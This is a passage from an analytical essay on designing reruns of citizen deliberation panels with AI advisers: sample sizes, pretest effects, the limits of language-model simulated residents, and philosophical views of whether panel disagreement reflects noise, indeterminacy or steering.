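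In the first session, groups that discussed tax sharing moved 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, from local control towards voluntary sharing, while groups that discussed the airport hardly moved. The second comparison was less clear. Groups that had just started discussing tax sharing moved 0.32, but groups that had discussed it in the morning moved a further 0.09, which Farrar and colleagues suggest was a delayed effect of the earlier discussion. The last period also included a Sunday session on both topics, which makes the causes harder to separate.

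People carry over knowledge, among other things. Participants answered 37% of factual questions correctly before the weekend and 59% at the end. Nobody would want residents to unlearn correct survival figures, but a second adviser would be talking to better-informed people than the first did.

If the organiser runs a crossover, the first weekend should supply the main comparison, because it is a fresh-panel experiment on its own. The second weekend can show how firmly residents hold to their first conclusions, which a health service may want to know.

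Even a questionnaire before the weekend could change the deliberation, because a resident who has written "80" may feel obliged to defend it. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed experiments that test for such bias with the Solomon four-group design, in which some people in both the intervention and control groups skip the first measurement. They found ten suitable studies and could not tell whether the bias exists.

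One of the ten, a Norwegian study that trained pupils to teach sex education to others, shows what it might look like. The table shows how many of those already sexually active reported using a condom the last time they had sex.

| | Trained | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a questionnaire beforehand | 70% | 51% |
| Did not | 43% | 52% |

The training seemed to help only pupils who had first answered a questionnaire. But the trained group without a questionnaire had only 49 pupils, and the pattern was no longer statistically significant after a year.

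An organiser could test whether the first questionnaire changes the gap between advisers by having half of each adviser's panels skip it. With 12 panels per adviser, however, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about 27 points or more. Skipping the questionnaire for every panel is also defensible, since random assignment already makes the panels' starting views similar on average, but the organiser then cannot see how far anyone's views moved.

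### Simulated residents

Simulated people would solve the reset problem, because a computer can start each run with no memory of the last. But they may not react as real people do.

In the best-known test, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The first version of the study reported that the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). A revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, gives these figures:

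| Source of the predicted answer | Match with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

A figure like 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%, on the same scale. The best simulation covers about two thirds of the distance between that guess and a person's own consistency.

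Another common measure has a similar weakness. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared simulated people with their human counterparts in 19 studies, defines accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the width of the scale. If all residents' ratings lie between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, a simulation that always answers 50 scores at least 0.9, although it doesn't capture any differences between them. The study therefore needs its second measure, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers.

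A rerun depends more on whether simulated people respond to a change as real people do. Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both real and simulated people. The simulated effects were largely in the right order (a correlation of 0.92), but even the best-informed simulations typically produced effects 4.9 times too large. Simulated panels might therefore make an adviser look much more influential than it is.

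Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested simulated groups against a real deliberation, the 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. For each of six language models, they built 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments, then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

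| Share in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading the arguments | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After deliberating | 59% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel hardly moved and supported the reactors throughout, while the agents of all six models ended up against them. All six models could state the real outcome when asked directly, so the difference was not due to ignorance of the result. Jang and colleagues also had the agents go through the rounds without seeing anyone else's contributions. Their final shares were within 9 points of those in the debates, which means much of the agents' movement did not depend on discussion.

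In a separate survey, simulated people who shared a sex, age group, education level and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for real people. Panels drawn from such a population would probably vary less than real panels, so the organiser would underestimate the spread.

Simulated groups may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion. For the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups fully agreed by the end, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers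 on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the reasoning groups still fully agreed, but three quarters of them agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao's results only partly match the Korean results on whether agents influence each other. Hiding the other agents' messages cut full agreement from 87% to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. The influence seems to depend on the model and perhaps on the task, so an organiser would have to test it each time.

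The Korean test put the simulations at a disadvantage in some ways. The agents knew only five facts about each respondent and, in some runs, the person's first answer, while the real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators. Agents built from long interviews might do better. For now, simulated panels are more useful as a rehearsal. Jang and colleagues found that the number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled during a debate, and they suggest using agents to bring out arguments. Before real residents meet, an organiser could check whether the drug materials omit any of these arguments, although nobody has yet tested how well such arguments represent those of the public.

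### How many panels

An organiser with fresh panels has to decide how many to recruit. The calculation comes from cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as villages or clinics, to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this formula for the number of groups in each arm:

c = 2(z₁ + z₂)²(σ_b² + σ_w²/n) / Δ²

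Here c is the number of panels per adviser, n is the number of residents on a panel, and Δ is the smallest difference between advisers that the organiser wants to detect. σ_b is the standard deviation between panels that would remain if panels were very large, and σ_w is the standard deviation between residents on the same panel. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is Δ, z₂ is 0.84.

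The second bracket is the variance of the panel averages. If their standard deviation is 12 points, the bracket equals 144, and rearranging the formula gives

Δ = 2.80 × 12 × √(2/c)

The detectable difference, Δ, is about 14 points with 12 panels per adviser and about 7 points with 48, since halving it takes four times as many panels.

Adding residents to each panel helps much less. Suppose σ_b is 10 and σ_w is 23. With twelve residents per panel, these values give the standard deviation of 12.

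| Panels per adviser | Residents per panel | Residents per adviser | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 144 | 13.7 points |
| 12 | 24 | 288 | 12.6 points |
| 24 | 12 | 288 | 9.7 points |
| 12 | 48 | 576 | 12.0 points |
| 48 | 12 | 576 | 6.9 points |

Larger panels reduce only the σ_w²/n part of the variance. Residents on one panel hear the same stories and respond to the same dominant speaker, and adding more people doesn't remove that shared influence. With 12 panels per adviser, the study could not detect a difference below about 11 points, even if the panels were of unlimited size.

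Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a real example of this limit. Researchers planning a trial to promote breastfeeding had only 40 teams of midwives, 20 for each arm, and hoped to detect a rise in the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. If women with the same team were as similar as the highest estimate suggested, the trial could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 12 percentage points, however many women took part.

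The analysis should therefore reduce each panel to one number and compare those numbers. Treating the 144 residents per adviser as independent would produce a "significant" difference between two identical advisers about 24% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Whether 12 panels are enough depends on how much the advisers' effects differ. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, advisers built on a single moral theory moved individuals by about 0.7 standard deviations. With the numbers above, that would be about 17 points, which 12 panels could detect if panels react as individuals do. Two ordinary advisers probably differ less. If the true gap were 7 points, 12 panels would miss it about 70% of the time, so failing to find a significant difference would be little evidence that the gap is smaller than that. The 36-panel design compares three pairs of advisers, and tightening the test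 to allow for this raises the detectable difference to about 16 points.

The 12-point figure for how much panels vary is an assumption, because nobody has measured it. If the true figure were 18, 12 panels per adviser could detect only differences of about 21 points or more. A small pilot with real panels would give a rough estimate. Planning from simulated panels could leave the study far too small, because the number of panels required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the simulation made the effect look 4.9 times too large, the organiser would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the panels needed.

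### What to fix before the first panel meets

The organiser should publish the plan before any residents meet and keep a record of anything that departs from it.

- The question: the exact wording, the rule that the new one would replace, and the scale on which residents give their ratings.
- The materials: every page, chart and patient description that residents will see, as well as a full record of what the adviser tells them. Landy and colleagues found that differently worded versions of one question could produce opposite effects.
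- The order of topics: either one order for all panels, or orders assigned at random. A facilitator who chooses on the day may follow the mood of the room.
- The adviser's version and instructions: the identifier that the provider's system returns, the settings and the full text of the instructions. A product name is not enough. Shao called a model by two names and found that both led to the same underlying model in different modes. A provider may also update a model between the first panel and the last.
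- The agreement threshold: how many panels must reach the same verdict, and how to count residents who say nothing or leave early. The share of Shao's human groups that reached full agreement was 24%, 52% or 57%, depending on how the scoring treated people who had not taken part fully.
- Isolation: each resident serves on one panel only, and no panel learns another's verdict. Holding the panels on the same weekend would help, because residents of one town talk and a local newspaper may report the first vote. Even a false report could matter. In another online music market, with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray* reports that the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, and most of the songs then became as popular or unpopular as the false figures had suggested.

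## Whether spread means no single answer or a noisy process

Suppose the organiser runs all 36 panels, and 21 put younger patients first while 15 refuse to. The split could come from accidents of the process, the advisers, real differences between the residents, or the lack of a single answer to the question. Philosophers disagree about what lasting disagreement between careful people would show, and so about which of these differences count as mistakes.

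### One correct answer that some people miss

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that something is truly desirable only if everyone would want it once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people have no false beliefs about how to get what they want, and their desires form a coherent whole. "Everyone" includes every possible being, not just actual people. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) explains that if all actual people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and people in some other possible world might agree on something else.

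*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes Smith's three reasons for expecting convergence. People already agree firmly about many moral matters, argument has ended some disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's worst ones, and we can often explain why today's persist without supposing that rational people would have them. On this view, if two panels disagree about the drug, at least one of them has probably missed something.

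Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that Smith had justified neither his claim that reasons require convergence nor his confidence that it would happen. Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer's and T. M. Scanlon's. Each considers the other's premises, finds satisfying grounds to reject them, and reaches a coherent position. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To say which of them started from bad premises, we would already have to know what is desirable, which convergence was supposed to tell us.

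Smith still believes there is one answer, but he now argues for it from the nature of agency. He thinks agents have a built-in standard for being good of their kind, just as a parasite is good of its kind if it feeds successfully on its host. He thinks moral duties follow from this standard for every agent capable of reflection. His argument doesn't depend on the moral opinions people already hold, which are what a panel mostly works with.

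Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles, so their followers are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, consequentialists for those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and contractualists for those that nobody could reasonably reject. According to Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), Scanlon denied that his own contractualism fits this scheme.

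Parfit also listed innocent causes of disagreement (Baumann 2018, *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*). People may not know the relevant facts, may be under a distorting influence, or may use the same words for different concepts. All three could affect the drug panels. One panel might misread the survival figures, another might be swayed because several members have elderly parents, and a third might understand "first" as a tie-breaker.

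Baumann objects that theories which agree about every act can still give incompatible explanations of why acts are right or wrong. Panels can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. One might vote for younger patients because they would gain more years, and another because they have had fewer years so far. The two panels would disagree about an older patient who would gain more years than a younger one.

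Smith's condition concerns ideal reasoners, and Parfit's concerns the best versions of theories that took centuries to develop. A split among 36 panels after a weekend of deliberation is therefore weak evidence against a single correct answer.

### Answers that depend on who reflects

Idealizing subjectivism, as Carlsmith (2021) calls it in *On the limits of idealized values*, is a different view. It holds that a thing is valuable relative to a particular person because that person would value it after some ideal process of reflection. If this is true, two residents can reflect perfectly well, reach opposite views about age, and both be right relative to themselves. Many people already think this way about some choices, such as Kirwin's example of ice cream, where it would be strange to insist that someone who prefers vanilla to peanut butter is mistaken.

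The view allows that a person can be mistaken, since someone can want a thing only because of a false belief. Carlsmith worries that it doesn't say which process of reflection counts. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Reading it might bring him closer to what he really values, or it might brainwash him, and afterwards he would be sure that it had brought him closer.

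Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the process:

- Give the person all the facts. But the order in which someone learns things may affect where they end up, and facts alone do not settle how much weight to give simplicity against intuition.
- Use the process that the person now prefers. But people have conflicting preferences about how to reflect, and some would choose a process that locks in their ignorance.
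- Use the process that the person would prefer after reflecting. But a process can easily produce people who approve of it. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap."

The last problem affects any organiser who ends the weekend by asking residents whether they trust how they reached their verdict. A panel would probably say yes even if a skilful adviser had pushed it into its view.

Carlsmith thinks different processes may still converge, and if they don't, there may be patterns in their results. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. Beyond that, he thinks people have to decide for themselves how far to defer to what they would think under other conditions.

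This view treats spread between people differently from spread within one person's answers. If Anna always favours the young and Ben always favours a lottery, however often they reflect, neither has to be wrong. If Anna favours the young when she starts with survival figures and a lottery when she starts with patients' stories, there may be no single answer even for her.

### Questions with no determinate answer

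Some questions may have no answer for anyone. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield, 2016) describes a father watching his two-year-old in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. There seems to be no exact second at which looking away becomes wrong, so some length of time in between is a borderline case. The drug case has a similar series. Perhaps a patient who would gain thirty more years than another should come first, and one who would gain only an extra week should not, with no exact point where priority begins.

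Philosophers explain borderline cases in three ways. On a semantic account, our words are imprecise, as when nobody has settled whether an orange-red apple counts as "red". On an epistemic account, there is an exact boundary, but we cannot know where it is. On an ontic account, the vagueness is in the world, and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfectly precise language.

Schoenfield argues that if moral truths exist independently of what we think, and some moral questions are vague, then the vagueness must be ontic, meaning that it is in the world itself. One difficulty for the semantic account is that another community might use "permissible" slightly more liberally than we do, and apply it to looking away for 50 seconds. If usage fixed the boundary, their claim could be true when they make it and false when we do, yet the two communities seem to be disagreeing about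 the same thing. Sud, in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that a realist can explain this shared subject by the role that moral words play in our thinking, and so keep a semantic account. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends the epistemic account. Schoenfield leaves the defence of ontic vagueness to others, including Elizabeth Barnes and J. Robert G. Williams, who have developed a general theory of it.

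A question can also be hard without being a borderline case. Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) proposes that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Putting younger patients first and holding a lottery might be on a par.

A single moral question can be indeterminate even if there are moral truths in general. Enoch points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realism is only the claim that there are some objective moral truths.

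### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein approach variation from psychology. In their book *Noise* (2021), noise means unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. They divide it into three parts:

- Level noise is variation in people's average judgments. One judge is harsher than another across all cases.
- Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. A judge may be lenient in general but harsh on fraud.
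- Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, for example because of mood.

An invented example shows how the parts add up. Three residents rate from 0 to 100 how strongly to favour younger patients in three situations. Each resident rates every situation on two days, and the table gives the average.

| Resident | The drug | Kidney transplants | Ventilators | Average |
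|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 78 | 56 | 52 | 62 |
| Ben | 54 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Carla | 48 | 44 | 22 | 38 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Anna's average is 12 points above the group's and Carla's is 12 below. The variance of 12, 0 and −12 is (144 + 0 + 144)/3 = 96, so level noise is √96, or 9.8 points.

If Anna differed from the others only in her level, she would rate the drug 60 + 12 = 72. She rated it 78, which is 6 points higher. Six of the nine ratings differ by 6 points from the ratings expected from level alone, and the other three match, so the variance is 6 × 36/9 = 24 and pattern noise is 4.9 points.

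Finally, suppose that every rating was 5 points above the figure in the table on one day and 5 below it on the other. Occasion noise is then 5 points, with a variance of 25. The total variance is 96 + 24 + 25 = 145, so the standard deviation is about 12 points.

The organiser needs several situations and repeated ratings to make this division. If residents rate only the drug, and only once, Anna's 78 could come from a general preference for the young, a view specific to this drug, or a good mood.

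Calling the variation "unwanted" involves a philosophical assumption. If there is one correct answer, level, pattern and occasion noise are all error. If the answer depends on who reflects, level and pattern noise may simply be differences in what Anna, Ben and Carla value, and only occasion noise is clearly a fault. Nearly everyone can agree to reduce variation caused by a resident's mood, because nobody would defend mood as a reason for a judgment.

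### When people disagree with themselves

Occasion noise usually goes unmeasured. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that surveys of people's moral preferences meant to guide AI systems almost always question each person only once.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave the same people the same sacrificial dilemmas, about harming some people to save others, in three sessions 6 to 8 days apart. Some people's judgments changed between sessions. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) compared judgments about such dilemmas with responses to two questionnaires about moral values. All three kinds of judgment were about equally stable on three measures. When judgments changed, the changes were not easily explained by people having reconsidered the reasons.

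The wording of a case can also change one person's judgment of it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing on the same participants and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

These experiments fit the drug panels imperfectly. Residents who have argued for a weekend may hold steadier views than people answering a survey. But when people remember their earlier answers, a retest can make their views look more stable than they are.

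Even a little instability in individual votes can change the verdict when a panel is closely divided. Suppose each resident has the same chance of voting differently on another day, independently of the others, and a verdict favoring younger patients needs seven of twelve votes.

| Chance that a resident switches | A 9–3 panel loses its majority | A 7–5 panel loses its majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% of the time | 36% of the time |
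| 20% | 17% of the time | 46% of the time |

A 7–5 verdict is therefore fragile even if nine residents in ten would vote the same way again.

### What each explanation predicts

Noise, indeterminacy and steering should respond differently when the organiser changes the design.

| Change to the design | Noise | Indeterminacy | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh residents, same adviser and procedure | Verdicts vary without a clear pattern | The same few positions return, with the same reasons | Verdicts lean the same way |
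| Larger panels and more time | The spread shrinks | Residents stay in separate groups | The gap between advisers remains |
| A different adviser | The average hardly changes | The groups keep their positions | The average moves |

The spread could come from a noisy process. Under the earlier assumption, panel averages have a standard deviation of 12 points, of which 10 would remain in very large panels. Suppose that meeting for three weekends instead of one gives every panel time to reach the considerations that only some had reached before, and that this cuts the 10 points to 4.

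| | 12 residents | 48 residents |
|---|---|---|
| One weekend | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Three weekends | 7.7 | 5.2 |

Larger panels again help only a little by themselves. Repeating the same weekend makes the average verdict more precise, though individual verdicts still vary as much. With 16 repeats, the standard error of the average is 12/√16, or 3 points.

**Indeterminacy.** Now suppose that half the residents rate near 75 and half near 30, and that both groups stay there after three weekends. Both accept that older patients have a fair claim to the drug and that extra years of life matter. They know the same facts and have heard each other's arguments, but they weigh the two reasons differently.

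Panel averages would hide this. The overall average is 52.5, a rating that no resident holds. The averages of randomly chosen panels would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points with 12 residents and 3.3 with 48. The spread would shrink as panels grew, which would make it look like noise around the overall average. The organiser should therefore plot individual ratings too.

Vagueness of Schoenfield's kind would produce a slightly different pattern. All panels would put the younger patient first if she would gain thirty more years, and none would if she would gain only an extra week. They might split if she would gain between five and twelve more years. Giving panels more time to deliberate would narrow this range if the split came from noise, but would leave it about as wide if the split came from vagueness.

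**Steering.** Suppose three advisers each work with 12 panels, and the panels average 70 with the first adviser, 51 with the second and 49 with the third. If the standard deviation among panels is 12 points, the standard error of the difference between two advisers' averages is 12 × √(2/12), or 4.9 points, so a gap of about 20 is unlikely to be chance. Another 12 panels meet a human expert and average 50. Panels of 48 members with the first adviser average 70 again.

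This shows that the first adviser changes the result, but perhaps by mentioning something important that the others leave out. The organiser can test this by adding the first adviser's main argument to the printed materials for the other advisers' panels. If those panels also rise to about 70, and stay there after hearing the best objections, the argument probably caused the rise. If they stay near 50, the influence comes from something else, such as the adviser's tone or the questions it asks, and steering is the better explanation.

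Real results may mix all three patterns. The recorded choices may also explain very little, as in the immigration study.

### When the patterns mislead

Stable groups do not prove that there is no single answer. Suppose most residents near 30 grew up in families that taught them to defer to the old, and most of those near 75 did not. Someone who thinks value depends on who reflects can say that upbringing gave the two groups different values and that neither is mistaken. Parfit could call the upbringing a distorting influence. The ratings would be the same on either view. Similarly, Singer and Scanlon each understand the other's reasons and still disagree, yet Smith thinks there is a correct answer.

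Indeterminacy can also look like noise. If a resident understands a question well enough to see that neither option is better, she may pick one at random and pick the other when asked again next month.

More time does not always reduce error. In an informational cascade, the first few speakers can settle a panel's view, and further weekends may only give residents more reasons to defend it. With more time, Carlsmith's egoist reader would also grow surer of his new values, and the walkers in the Forethought essay drift further apart. If the spread between panels that started with different topics widens over three weekends, the organiser has evidence that the starting topic matters, but not about which one is better.

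Agreement can mislead too. The advisers may all share a bias, and the residents may all share their town's prejudices. The simulated agents in Freivogel's study converged partly because he had given them all a preference for simple theories. In Smith's imaginary world where everyone wants only pleasure, agreement is complete but still accidental.

### Questions that reruns leave open

More panels could not settle some disputes, such as the one between Schoenfield and Hawthorne. If the panels always split over a gap of eight years, Schoenfield can say that the case is indeterminate and Hawthorne can say that there is an exact boundary nobody can know, because both expect careful people to keep disagreeing.

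Reruns can measure how far apart Anna and Carla are, how stable each one's view is, and what changes it, but they cannot show whether the two ought to agree. Whether their remaining disagreement is a mistake depends on whether there is a correct answer that applies to both.

The panels' verdicts also cannot show that the procedure behind them was a good one. An organiser who trusts the results from three weekends more than those from one has already decided that longer reflection is better, and preferring balanced advisers or secret votes involves similar judgments. There are good arguments for these choices, but a panel's approval of its own procedure is not one of them, because a panel that followed another procedure might approve of that one.
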